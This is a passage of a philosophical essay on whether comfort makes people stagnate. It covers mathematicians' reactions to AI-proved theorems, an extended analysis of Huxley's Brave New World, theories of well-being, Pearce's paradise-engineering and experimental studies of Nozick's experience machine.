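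Even the crowding explanation is uncertain. Universe 25 held far fewer mice than its nests had room for, and *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* points out that Calhoun published little of his data and did not rule out disease or inbreeding. In a 1966 thesis, Kessler packed mice from four strains even more tightly, and their populations stayed stable. Mice that had stopped breeding normally in the crowd could reproduce again once they had more space. A 1971 attempt produced no overpopulation in its main experiment. Universe 25 is therefore poor evidence about how crowding affects mice, and even weaker evidence about whether people stop striving once they are comfortable.

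### Chess and mathematics after the machines

People might also lose motivation when a machine can do something better than any human. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone alive. Yet people still play in clubs and tournaments, and online chess boomed in 2020, when lockdowns kept people at home and a television drama about a chess prodigy became a hit. Nobody knows how many people would be playing if computers had stayed weak.

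Chess has an advantage over many activities because players and spectators want a contest between people, and nobody needs the moves themselves. Tournaments ban help from computers for the same reason that marathons ban bicycles. Mathematicians also enjoy difficulty, but people have been paying them for theorems, which a machine can supply.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 students and staff at Berkeley that their profession might not survive. They were angry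 and interrupted every slide with questions.

The reaction intensified as more results arrived. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who cried so hard after OpenAI's October release that he woke his daughter. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described "enormous grief", but also said that he felt exhilarated on some days. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The formal proof ran to 17 million lines of code.

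Many of the mathematicians evidently wanted to be the ones who found out whether these conjectures were true, or at least to belong to a community that could. If they had only wanted to know the answers, their distress would be puzzling, because now they knew. Unlike Nietzsche's last human beings, they have wants that have not shrunk to fit what is available.

It is less clear that mathematicians will carry on. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on the Xena project blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that one postdoctoral researcher was considering leaving the field. A doctoral student began to wonder what the point was after ChatGPT proved, at the first attempt, a lemma the student had been stuck on. Buzzard himself wakes up excited every morning. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze refuses to use AI, and the Association for Human Mathematics lets its members commit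 to doing the same. They are trying to give mathematics something like the rule in chess that bans players from using engines during games.

Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of mathematics. Many now quote a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who held that mathematics exists to produce human understanding and that theorems are a means to it. Buzzard thinks this is more than an excuse invented under pressure, because the results that won the biggest prizes had long brought new ideas. He repeats an example from Scholze about elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study. When two people found a record-breaking curve, they explained it geometrically. The curves that later broke the record came as equations without an explanation, and Scholze says nobody really learned anything from them. As long as machines produce proofs that no one understands, people who want to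 understand them will have work to do.

That work may not attract everyone the old rewards did. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. If one remark can have that effect, a machine that proves almost everything first could discourage many people. This desire for credit is a peaceful form of Fukuyama's wish for recognition, and it suggests that some people will stop striving when there is no credit left to win.

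Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, takes little comfort in the idea that people can still write proofs for fun, because nobody is going to pay them for it, though an early-career mathematician might find some time in the evenings. The mathematicians are therefore an imperfect test of Stagnation, since some of them fear for their livelihoods as well as their purpose. Their most vivid statements also date from within weeks of the news, and their grief may fade within months as they become absorbed in new problems.

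### Comfort from birth

All of this evidence concerns partial comfort. The cash recipients still had rent to pay, most Swedish winners could not have retired on their prizes, and the mathematicians had known the news for only a few months. They also lived among people who admired effort. When a lottery winner stays home on Monday, her friends are still at work, which gives her a reason besides money to go back. That reason would disappear if everyone had won, and a trial that pays only a few people in each town cannot measure the effect of losing it.

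The biggest gap in the evidence is that no study followed people whose every want had been met since birth. The adults in these studies formed their ambitions while they still needed to earn a living, and they may have kept those ambitions once they were comfortable. A finding about disability suggests why this could matter. Replication Index describes a 2014 study by Kathleen Bogart, who found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later. The difference remained even after decades of living with an acquired disability. The proposed explanation is that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while the others have to revise an idea they already had.

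The comparison with comfort is loose, and the people in Bogart's study were not stagnating. But if ideals form in this way, children who never had to try for anything might grow up with ideals that require no trying, and studies of adults would then make Stagnation look less likely than it is. However, children already invent difficulties that nobody rewards, such as by refusing to step on the cracks in a pavement. Some appetite for challenge probably does not depend on scarcity, though nobody has been able to observe whether it would last into adulthood in a world that never required it.

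## Brave New World: how people are made to want what they get

In *Brave New World*, the state shapes children's ambitions. Huxley set the novel in London in A.F. 632, about AD 2540, in a calendar that starts with Henry Ford's first Model T. Ten World Controllers rule the planet's two billion people. One Controller, Mustapha Mond, is proud of how content the people are, and says that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

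A rich state could give people most of what they want by producing a great deal, but to stop them wanting anything else, it has to change the people themselves. Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes without anyone intending it, whereas the World State employs thousands of officials to adjust what people want.

According to *Brave New World at 75* (Nicol, 2007), Huxley began the novel as a parody of H. G. Wells's *Men Like Gods* (1923). Wells's utopia has no parliament, police or prisons, and its motto is "Our education is our government". Huxley's Controllers also govern by education, but they begin before birth and do not try to make anyone wise.

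### Before birth and in the nursery

At the Central London Hatchery, technicians fertilise eggs and grow the embryos in bottles. Officials called Predestinators calculate how many people of each kind society will need, and the staff prepare each embryo for one of five castes, from Alpha down to Epsilon. Alphas and Betas each grow from a separate egg. The technicians make each lower-caste egg divide into up to ninety-six identical twins, and they give the lowest castes the least oxygen. The shortage affects the brain first, so an Epsilon who works a lift all day is not intelligent enough to find it dull.

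Other treatments fit embryos to their future jobs. Those bound for the tropics pass through warm and cool tunnels and are exposed to hard X-rays in the cool ones, so the babies come out with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers, who will make repairs in mid-air, get a double supply of blood substitute whenever their bottles are upside down. A guide at the Hatchery says these engineers are only truly happy standing on their heads. The Director tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

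The nursery staff then remove particular wants. They set eight-month-old Deltas in front of roses and picture books, and wait until the babies are happily pulling off petals. Then a nurse sets off a siren and alarm bells and gives the babies a mild electric shock through the floor. After two hundred such lessons, the Deltas will hate books and flowers for life. The Director thinks that reading would waste the lower castes' time and might undo some of their other training.

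The scene had some basis in the psychology of the time. Nicol compares it to experiments by John B. Watson, the American founder of behaviourism, who used loud noises to make his subjects afraid of harmless things. Watson boasted that, given a dozen infants, he could turn any one of them into a doctor, an artist or a thief, whatever the child's talents, though he later admitted he was exaggerating. In his best-known experiment, he taught a single baby to fear a white rat. This is evidence that an infant can learn a fear, but it is far from showing that the fear will last for life, or that a government could build a whole character from such lessons.

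Shocks are too crude to teach a child to be pleased with her caste, so the staff use hypnopaedia, or sleep-teaching. In Huxley's account, early experimenters failed because they tried to teach facts. A boy who had heard about the Nile in his sleep could recite that it was the longest river in Africa, but he burst into tears when asked which African river was the longest. Slogans work better because the children don't have to understand them. Beta children hear, 120 times a night, three nights a week, that Alphas work terribly hard, Gammas are stupid, and it is lovely to be a Beta. In other lessons, children hear "I do love flying" and "ending is better than mending". Huxley calls this "adapting future demand to future industrial supply".

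Children also hear that everybody is happy now, 150 times every night for twelve years. When Bernard Marx, a discontented Alpha psychologist, asks his girlfriend Lenina Crowne whether she wishes she were free, she answers that she is free to have a wonderful time, and repeats that everybody is happy nowadays. The Director boasts that the state's suggestions make up the part of an adult's mind that "judges and desires and decides".

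### Keeping adults content

Adults get what they want quickly. Mond thinks that strong feelings build up in the interval between a desire and its satisfaction, so the Controllers keep the interval short, which helps keep wants from growing into passions. He asks some students whether any of them has had to wait a long time for something he wanted. One says he once waited nearly four weeks for a girl to accept him, and that it was horrible.

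People take the drug soma for any unhappiness that remains. Lower-caste workers queue for four half-gramme tablets at the end of each working day, and six on Saturdays. Linda, a woman whose looks have made her an outcast, takes as much as twenty grammes a day, which her doctor expects to kill her within a month or two. He lets her have it because she has no serious work to do.

Constant company keeps people from discovering new wants. Mond says that the state makes people hate solitude and arranges their lives so that they are hardly ever alone. When Bernard stops his helicopter above the Channel to look at the sea in peace, Lenina is frightened and reaches for the radio. Bernard's friend Helmholtz Watson, who writes slogans for the state, shows why the Controllers might worry about solitude. After a week or two without his committees and girlfriends, he begins to feel he has something important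 to write, though he doesn't know what.

Citizens also remind one another what they are supposed to enjoy when years of sleep-teaching haven't been enough. Lenina admits to her friend Fanny that she hasn't felt very keen on promiscuity lately. Fanny sympathises, but tells her that one has to make the effort.

The state cannot give people everlasting life, so it tries to stop them minding death. From the age of eighteen months, children spend two mornings a week in a hospital for the dying, where they get the best toys and, on death days, chocolate cream. Doctors have also abolished the signs of ageing. Mond explains that old people used to give up their pleasures and take to religion or thinking, but people's tastes at sixty are now the same as at seventeen.

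The Controllers require everyone to have a monthly treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate, which suggests that some appetite for danger survives all this. The treatment floods the body with adrenalin to produce the effects of fear and rage. Mond claims that it does a person as much good as murdering Desdemona would, with less inconvenience. Huxley evidently thought comfortable people would still need excitement, but his Controllers meet that need without letting anyone do anything difficult.

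Mond has also banned Shakespeare, along with every other book from before A.F. 150. He says that people wouldn't understand *Othello*, and that beautiful old things might attract them. These reasons seem to conflict, but both are true of Helmholtz. He is thrilled by Shakespeare's phrases and calls him a superb propaganda technician. But he laughs until he cries when Juliet begs her mother to delay her wedding, because he finds mothers obscene and can't see why Juliet doesn't just say that she is sleeping with someone else.

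The state cannot manage the wants of a few people, so it exiles them to islands. Mond calls exile a reward, and Helmholtz treats it as one. Helmholtz asks for a bad climate because he thinks it will help him write, and Mond suggests the Falklands. Both men are pleased with the arrangement, which also keeps a capable, discontented man away from anyone who might copy him.

### Mond's case and its invented experiments

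Mond makes his case to John, a young man whom Londoners call the Savage. John is Linda's son and grew up on the New Mexico reservation where she was stranded. He has read Shakespeare and is horrified by the rows of identical twins. He asks why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha, since it can produce whatever it wants from its bottles.

Mond replies that in A.F. 473 the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants and settled 22,000 Alphas there. They gave the Alphas all the equipment they needed and left them to govern themselves. The Alphas farmed the land badly and went on strike in every factory. Those with menial jobs schemed to get better ones, and those with good jobs schemed to keep them. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 had died, the other 3,000 asked the Controllers to take over again.

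In the second experiment, the Controllers cut the working day in Ireland to four hours. The extra three and a half hours of leisure led to unrest and a large increase in soma consumption. The Controllers have therefore shelved thousands of plans for labour-saving machines. They could synthesise all the world's food, but they keep a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer. Mond says it would be cruel to give the workers more free time.

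Huxley made up both results, so they are not evidence about what people would do. He could just as easily have written that the Alphas shared the chores and lived in peace. The details he invented for Cyprus, including the date and the number of dead, are so specific that readers may feel they have learned something about equality.

Even within the story, the experiments support Mond less than he thinks. He says that an Alpha would go mad doing an Epsilon's work because of how the state breeds and conditions Alphas. If so, the Cyprus experiment tested people whom the state had already made unfit to share the chores. The Irish workers presumably came from the same kind of nursery as the Deltas, who learn as babies to hate books and flowers and later to hate being alone, so it is not surprising that they could not think of anything to do with their free time.

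Mond's argument is also circular. He needs Epsilons because somebody has to do the menial work. But he has an office full of plans for machines that could do much of that work, and he doesn't use them because the workers would have nothing to do. He could build the machines and stop producing Epsilons, and in a generation or two nobody would be left who would be hurt by the leisure. He never considers this, and his earlier answer to John that a society of Alphas would cut the Controllers' throats suggests why.

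### Stagnation as a policy

The World State's motto is "Community, Identity, Stability", and Mond tells the students that stability is the primal and ultimate need. His reason is that the population has come to depend on machines, and a thousand million people would starve if the machines stopped. Running them takes steady workers, and miserable people are not steady. So although Mond often talks as if happiness were the World State's purpose, he values it partly because it keeps the machines running. In his 1946 foreword to the novel, Huxley also gives the rulers' aim as social stability.

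The treatment of the Deltas shows that the state puts consumption ahead of satisfaction. Officials once conditioned the lower castes to love flowers, so that they would keep paying for transport to the countryside. They went and enjoyed it, but bought nothing there. "A love of nature keeps no factories busy," the Director reasons. Officials therefore taught later generations to hate the countryside but love country sports, which require elaborate equipment. If the aim had been satisfaction, the flowers would have been ideal, because they gave pleasure and cost nothing.

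Mond treats science in the same way. He was once a good physicist, and he calls official science "a cookery book", with recipes that nobody may add to without permission from the head cook, who is now Mond himself. He reads a brilliant paper on the idea of purpose in biology and forbids its publication. He thinks its theory may well be true, but fears it could lead the higher castes to believe that life has a goal beyond well-being, such as greater knowledge. He also puts the author under supervision, and sighs that it would be fun not to have to think about happiness.

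The biologist was living in comfort when he wrote the paper, and so was Mond when he did his illicit physics. Helmholtz is a squash champion who is said to have had 640 lovers in under four years, and he still wants to write something better than slogans. All three men kept striving even though they had what they wanted, and somebody in authority had to stop them.

*Brave New World* is therefore a poor illustration of the idea that comfort makes people stagnate. The novel contains both Supply and Stagnation, but the Controllers impose them separately, and they ration science because they expect comfortable people to keep making discoveries. It is a better warning about rulers who want nothing to change. Lock-in also depends on those rulers, since the Epsilons could never reform the World State but Mond could have allowed the paper he suppressed to be published.

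### The soma riot

The police appear in chapter 15, after Linda has died in the Park Lane Hospital for the Dying. Her son John walks out of the ward distraught and meets a crowd of 162 Deltas, the hospital's menial staff, waiting for their soma. An official has just quietened them by threatening to withhold it. John tells them the drug is poison and asks whether they like being slaves. They stare at him. "I'll make you be free whether you want to or not," he says, and begins throwing the tablets out of the window.

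The Deltas attack John, and Helmholtz, laughing, joins in on his side. The police arrive in gas masks. They spray soma vapour into the air, shoot the fiercest with water pistols full of anaesthetic, and play a recording called "Synthetic Anti-Riot Speech Number Two (Medium Strength)". Within two minutes the Deltas are weeping and kissing one another, and officials fetch a fresh supply of pills.

In *Brave New World Revisited*, a set of essays on how his predictions were turning out, Huxley (1958) described punishment in the World State as "infrequent and generally mild". The riot fits that description, since nobody is badly hurt. But the police have a medium-strength speech, so they presumably also have a strong one and have needed such speeches before. The official's threat also shows that whoever supplies something people cannot do without can control them by withholding it.

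The World State was much more violent at first. After a war that began in A.F. 141, the Controllers tried to force everyone to consume a fixed amount each year. Many people refused, and went back to nature or to reading. The authorities machine-gunned eight hundred of them at Golders Green and gassed two thousand more at the British Museum. After these massacres, the Controllers decided that force didn't work and turned to growing people in bottles and teaching them in their sleep. Mond remarks that without the islands he would probably have to put misfits like Helmholtz in the lethal chamber.

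John, however, is no better than Mond at asking people what they want. When the Deltas don't answer his question about slavery, he answers it for them. He comes to hate the people he is trying to rescue, and he has nothing to offer them in place of the drug. If he had succeeded, they would have gone home without their pills to a life nobody had taught them to enjoy sober. Mond could at least point out that they like the life he gives them, though John could reply that Mond made them like it. The two men later argue about whether contented people can be degraded and whether there is a right to be unhappy.

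### The Grand Inquisitor's bargain

The idea of trading freedom for happiness was already in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to Seville during the Inquisition. The Grand Inquisitor, an old cardinal, arrests Christ and tells him he is no longer wanted. Christ had refused to win followers by turning stones into bread, because he wanted people to choose him freely. The Inquisitor thinks this asked too much of people. He says most of them find freedom a torment and will gladly surrender it to anyone who feeds them and decides for them. In his view, the Church's rulers will bear the burden of knowing the truth so that everyone else can live like happy children.

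Mond resembles the Inquisitor in several ways. He keeps the Bible locked in a safe, and he knows what his subjects are missing. He too has sacrificed some of his own happiness for theirs. As a young man he had to choose between an island, where he could have continued his research, and a career that might make him a Controller. He gave up the research, sometimes regrets it, and calls happiness, particularly other people's, "a hard master". Huxley quotes the Inquisitor episode in the 1958 essays, so he knew it by then, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that he had it in mind in 1931.

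The two rulers disagree about human nature. The Inquisitor believes that people are too weak for freedom and will give it up voluntarily, whereas Mond's officials make people weak. An Epsilon has no freedom to surrender because technicians damaged his brain before he could exercise it. Only the survivors of the war, nearly five centuries earlier, made anything like the Inquisitor's bargain. Mond says they were ready to let the government control even their appetites ("Anything for a quiet life"), but nobody alive in his time has agreed to this.

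If the Inquisitor were right about people, Mond could hand out bread and soma and close the Hatchery. The Controllers seem to run their nurseries partly to prevent anyone from growing up like the Underground Man, another of Dostoevsky's characters.

### Loving one's servitude

In the 1946 foreword, Huxley considered how a real government might achieve something similar. An efficient totalitarian state, he wrote, would not have to coerce its slaves, because they would "love their servitude", a phrase he echoed in his letter to Orwell three years later. Newspapers, schools and propaganda ministries were already trying to produce this feeling, but he thought their methods were crude. They had succeeded most by not mentioning certain subjects, which spared the government from having to win arguments about them. He expected the atomic bomb project to be followed by great state research projects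 on what officials would call "the problem of happiness".

The first requirement was economic security, without which nobody would love their servitude. But Huxley thought that people soon take security for granted, so it would not be enough. This agrees with the novel, where comfort alone does not keep people docile. He listed four further things that rulers would need:

1. better techniques of suggestion, using infant conditioning and later drugs
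2. a science of human differences, so that managers could put each person in the right job and nobody would be left with a grievance to spread
3. a substitute for alcohol and other narcotics that gave more pleasure and did less harm
4. a system of eugenics to make people more alike, which would take generations

He also expected rulers to encourage sexual freedom as they took away political freedom, because it would help reconcile people to the loss. In 1931 he had placed his utopia six hundred years in the future, but he now thought it might arrive within a century if nobody destroyed the world first. Twenty years of that century remain, and nobody has invented soma or found a way to teach morals to sleeping children.

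By 1958 Huxley expected his dystopia to arrive sooner than he once had, but he had given up one of its methods. He now ruled out genetic standardisation for practical purposes, because human beings would go on breeding at random for a long time. Rulers would have to shape people entirely after birth. This matters because Mond's technicians limit the Epsilons' brains so that they like dull work, whereas a government with an ordinary population would have to satisfy people who could get bored.

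Huxley had already told Orwell that gentle methods would work better than terror, and his main addition was to explain why. He argued that punishment stops bad behaviour for a while but does not reduce the tendency to it, and often does other damage. Rewarding the behaviour that rulers want, he thought, is more effective in the long run.

He also proposed a new route to the World State, through overpopulation. Growing numbers would strain scarce resources, and governments would take more power to deal with the resulting unrest and not give it back. He thought it a safe bet that within twenty years all the world's overpopulated and underdeveloped countries would be totalitarian. But in 1977, nineteen years later, Indian voters removed their government in a free election. This route also starts from hunger, so it might explain how people come to live under a dictator but not how they come to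 be content.

Huxley's best example of control by reward was the Soviet Union after Stalin. Engineers and scientists there earned high salaries, paid moderate taxes and had considerable freedom in their work, while the poor still lived under the threat of punishment. Good pay alone isn't servitude, since firms in free countries also pay good engineers well. But the Soviet state would punish its engineers if they strayed into politics, so their rulers, like Mond, still kept the police in reserve.

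## Are contented people without freedom or growth badly off?

Chapter 17 of *Brave New World* is a conversation, mostly about God, between Mond and John, whose two friends Mond has just exiled. Mond reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, and concludes that people who stay young and prosperous until they die don't need religion.

John suggests that pleasure can be a punishment. In *King Lear*, the dying villain Edmund agrees that the gods are just. Mond replies that nowadays Edmund would be sitting in a pneumatic chair with his arm round a girl, chewing sex-hormone gum. John asks whether the gods have punished that Edmund just as heavily, by using his pleasures to degrade him.

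Mond asks John, "Degrade him from what position?" A happy, hard-working citizen who buys plenty of goods is perfect by the World State's standard. John can call him degraded only by some other standard, and Mond says people have to stick to "one set of postulates", just as they can't play one game by the rules of another.

Mond is right that degradation implies a comparison. But his argument would justify any society that judged people by its own rules. A slave-owner could say that a docile slave is perfect by the standards of slavery. So both John and Mond need to defend their standards. John defends his with a line from *Troilus and Cressida*, that value "dwells not in particular will", meaning that a thing can be precious in itself, whatever anyone thinks of it. Mond says this is going rather far, and they drop the point.

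John then stops arguing about other people and says what he wants for himself, which includes poetry, real danger, freedom and sin. Mond tells him he is claiming the right to be unhappy, which includes the right to have cancer, go hungry, catch typhoid and be tortured by pain. After a long silence, John claims them all, and Mond shrugs and says he's welcome to them.

John should have refused half the list, because a city can have poetry without typhoid. By claiming a right to be unhappy, he also changes the subject from how well people's lives are going to whether they are free. People may have a right to smoke even though it is bad for them, and John could likewise have a right to misery even if the citizens of London were better off than he is.

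Huxley does not offer John's own life as the better alternative either. John moves to an abandoned lighthouse in Surrey. He spends his first night in prayer, holding out his arms as if on a cross until he almost faints from the pain, and he later kills himself.

### Three verdicts on a Delta

Philosophers who ask what makes a life good for the person living it usually give one of three kinds of answer. Suppose one of the Deltas at the Park Lane Hospital likes his job, gets his soma on time and never wishes he were anyone else.

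Hedonists judge his life only by its pleasures and pains. The shocks in the nursery were bad for him, but decades of contentment outweigh them. A hedonist could complain that the state might have made him even happier, but she can't say he is badly off just because he is ignorant or unfree.

On a desire-satisfaction theory, the Delta also does well, because he gets what he wants. But his preferences are adaptive, and officials deliberately shaped them to fit what they intended to give him. Many desire theorists would rather not count this as a success, and they have two obvious ways to avoid doing so.

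They could count what the Delta would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly. But technicians kept him short of oxygen before he was born. A version of him who understood *Othello* well enough to choose it would have a very different mind, and that man's wishes might be a poor guide to what is good for the Delta.

Desire theorists could instead ignore any desires that the state trained into the Delta. But then hardly any of his desires would count, and the theory would give them almost no basis for judging his life. It is also hard to decide which kinds of training to rule out. Parents who read to their daughter every night may give her a love of books that she never chose. She can give up reading later if she likes, while the nursery staff intend the Delta's hatred of books to last for life. That difference is important, but it is a difference in freedom, which the Delta doesn't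 want.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists commonly include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and sometimes freedom. The Delta has little of any of these, so on this view he is badly off, however pleased he may be. John was trying to express a theory of this kind when he quoted Shakespeare, and it supports the Loss step more directly than the other two theories do.

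A defender of the Delta's life can ask where the list came from. John got his from Shakespeare and the reservation, and he would have a different one if he had been bred and conditioned in the World State. Mond says that people believe things because they were conditioned to. That applies to Mond's own beliefs too, but it still casts doubt on John's list. It is also strange to call a book good for a man who would scream at the sight of it. People who are sure that others are worse off than they feel have often harmed them, as John does when he throws away the Deltas' soma.

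John could have given Mond a better answer by saying that the officials degraded the Delta from the position he would have reached with enough oxygen. Severe iodine deficiency in pregnancy can similarly damage a child's brain. Many governments have iodine added to salt to prevent this, and nobody thinks they should first check whether the affected children are unhappy.

A hedonist can also explain this judgement. In our world, people with damaged brains tend to have harder lives, so we have good reason to prevent the damage. In Huxley's London, the damage makes a dull job bearable. She would have to say that iodine deficiency would be good for children if it reliably made them happier for life. Most people would find that hard to accept, but it is consistent.

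The answer about oxygen also doesn't cover the Alphas, whose brains the technicians leave alone. Someone can be sure that the Delta is badly off and still not want to reform him, because he is an adult whose training has left him unable to enjoy much else. The better reason for change is that the embryos still in their bottles could have other lives.

### Kass's warning and Blackford's reply

The American bioethicist Leon Kass used *Brave New World* in the debate over human cloning. Blackford (2003), in *Who's Afraid of the Brave New World?*, quotes his description of its citizens as "creatures of human shape but stunted humanity", who do not read, write, think, love or govern themselves. Kass fears that people will together create a dehumanised society without a dictator, by choosing one pleasant technology after another in the market.

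Kass's version is a better test of Loss than the novel because it removes the coercion. If people chose such a life freely, anyone who still thought it bad would have to object to the life itself.

Blackford, an Australian writer and philosopher, concedes that people could lead emotionally flattened lives and be "missing much of great value" without feeling unhappy. He also accepts that a liberal state could in principle pass laws to prevent this. But he thinks Kass doesn't always identify what is wrong. Kass complains that the citizens "fornicate", while Blackford thinks the trouble with their love affairs is that nobody feels very much, not that the lovers are unmarried.

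Blackford also wants evidence that we are heading for such a world. Kass finds it disquieting that Prozac is a little like soma, and that MTV is a little like the "feelies", the World State's films with touch. Blackford answers that Huxley's rulers designed their society to be as pleasant as possible, so almost any improvement in comfort will make ours resemble it in some way. Some resemblances are also misleading. Western societies have relaxed their rules about sex since 1932, which makes them more like Huxley's London, but this has allowed many gay people to have deep relationships that the old rules denied them.

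Blackford's reply is mainly about whether the market will produce a Brave New World. He and Kass largely agree that its people would be badly off, although they disagree about much else. But they don't mean quite the same thing by it. Blackford's test is emotional depth, so he might think villagers who love and grieve deeply may be doing fine, even if none of them has had a new idea for five hundred years. Kass might say the same, provided they read, think and run their own affairs. So a person can reject the World State for either man's reasons without believing that comfortable stagnation is always bad.

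### Pearce's better drugs

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks that Huxley's citizens aren't happy enough. In "Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering", in HedWeb's *High-Tech Jainism*, he argues that the novel has become a false symbol of universal happiness. The citizens need soma because they still have gloomy thoughts: Bernard is melancholic, Helmholtz is frustrated, and the Director is publicly humiliated. Pearce compares soma to a tranquilliser without a hangover, and he thinks Huxley included such a dull drug, along with electric-shock conditioning and a caste system, to put readers off.

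This is largely fair to the novel, and it weakens the novel as a case against hedonism. Readers may recoil from Lenina's life because it isn't much fun. To test whether happiness is enough, they would need to imagine people who were extremely happy but lacked freedom or growth.

Pearce proposes moving the whole range of human feeling above neutral while keeping the differences within it, rather than giving everyone a constant high. He imagines a scale on which −10 is a tendency to severe chronic depression, 0 is neutral and +10 is lifelong bliss. When he informally asked people what setting they would choose for a child, the average answer was +7 or +8. A woman whose mood varied between +6 and +10 wouldn't suffer, but she would still feel worse after making a mistake than after correcting it, so she could still learn from it.

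He also denies that such people would stagnate. Raising the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, strengthens motivation and widens the range of things a person enjoys doing. People in a mildly euphoric state called hypomania tend to have more ideas and do more. He thinks the World State stagnates because its rulers suppress science and criticism.

He is right about the rulers, but hypomania is weak evidence for the rest of his argument. Hypomanic people live among others who can restrain them, and Pearce admits that full mania can wreck other people's lives. No one has shown that a drop from +8 to +6 would make people reconsider their plans as effectively as misery does.

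In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, McCormick doubts that blissful people would try to change anything. He argues that unhappy people often lead social change because they feel the injustice of the existing order, and that empathy requires some experience of pain. Pearce himself predicts that drugs combined with virtual reality will probably surpass every other pleasure. McCormick therefore thinks Pearce needs to show that people wouldn't just retreat into private worlds and keep improving them.

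Comfortable people have led reforms, however. William Wilberforce, who campaigned in Parliament against the British slave trade, had inherited a fortune. But he could still feel distress at what he learned about the slave ships, and Pearce's people could not.

One of Pearce's own examples supports McCormick. Pearce imagines an alien civilisation that has abolished ageing, disease and unpleasant experience. He says that if human critics urged the aliens to bring suffering back, the aliens would think the critics were crazy. But he also says the aliens have made a catastrophic ethical mistake, because they turned inwards too soon and never came to rescue the suffering creatures on Earth. If he is right, very happy beings can be indifferent to others. Their indifference would be bad for us, but it doesn't follow that the aliens are badly off.

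### Nozick's experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined pleasure as good as it could be and asked whether anything was still missing. In the 1974 version of his thought experiment, neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. He asked whether we should plug in.

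He expected people to refuse. As Blackford summarises his reasons, we want to do certain things, be certain kinds of people and be in contact with the real world, and the machine gives us only the feeling of these. If he is right, one life can be better than another for the person living it even when the two feel the same from the inside, and defenders of Loss need a claim like this.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse the machine, and the best explanation is that reality is good for us in itself. A better explanation of the refusal would therefore weaken the argument.

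Philosophers usually think desire theories escape the objection, since most people want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that desire. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions this. One difficulty is that some people want to plug in, and a desire theorist would have to say that life in the machine is good for them. A government could also train children to want nothing else, and the theorist would then face the problem of the Delta again.

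### Experiments with the machine

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented Nozick's story to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. However, about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the story had ruled out. In such experiments, people worry that the machine might break down or mention responsibilities to others, although Nozick told readers to ignore such things. Professional philosophers also make these kinds of mistakes. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the story in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

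The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply showing "status quo bias", an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 he published a test that reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologises, and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

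De Brigard gave each group of 24 students a different description of the real life that awaited them. Among those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 50% of those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

The prison result is weak evidence of status quo bias, since a pleasant illusion is more fun than a cell. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% who chose reality as a sign of the bias without mentioning the prison. The Monaco result is more interesting because the students could have had both reality and great wealth, and half of them declined. But the group was tiny, and leaving also meant losing everybody they knew, which is a good reason to stay. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) mentions risk aversion as another possible cause.

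His test also has a flaw. If familiarity makes people prefer reality in Nozick's version, it will make them prefer the machine in De Brigard's. Weijers tried to remove this bias. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of 77 students said the machine would be best for him.

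So acceptance rose from 16% to 55%, but the status quo accounts for only part of the rise. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the size of each step:

- Rewording Nozick's story to remove distractions added about 16 percentage points.
- Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12.
- Saying that the stranger had already divided his life equally between the two added another 12.

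The last step is the cleanest measure of status quo bias. An earlier run of the experiment, with slightly different wording, produced a gap of the same size, 60% against 48%. Some of the second step may also be due to status quo bias, since people aren't as attached to a stranger's life as to their own. Status quo bias would then account for about 24 of the 40 points, close to Weijers's tentative guess of 25. The rest comes from removing the distractions, and perhaps from other differences between choosing for oneself and advising a stranger.

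Weijers then asked whether apparent attachment to the status quo might really be attachment to other people. He offered a machine to 140 Americans recruited online, and 42% thought accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines, and 68% accepted. Many people, then, seem to value reality largely because of the other people in it. This also suggests a kinder explanation of how De Brigard's students answered. They may have been loyal to the people they knew, even though those people were simulations.

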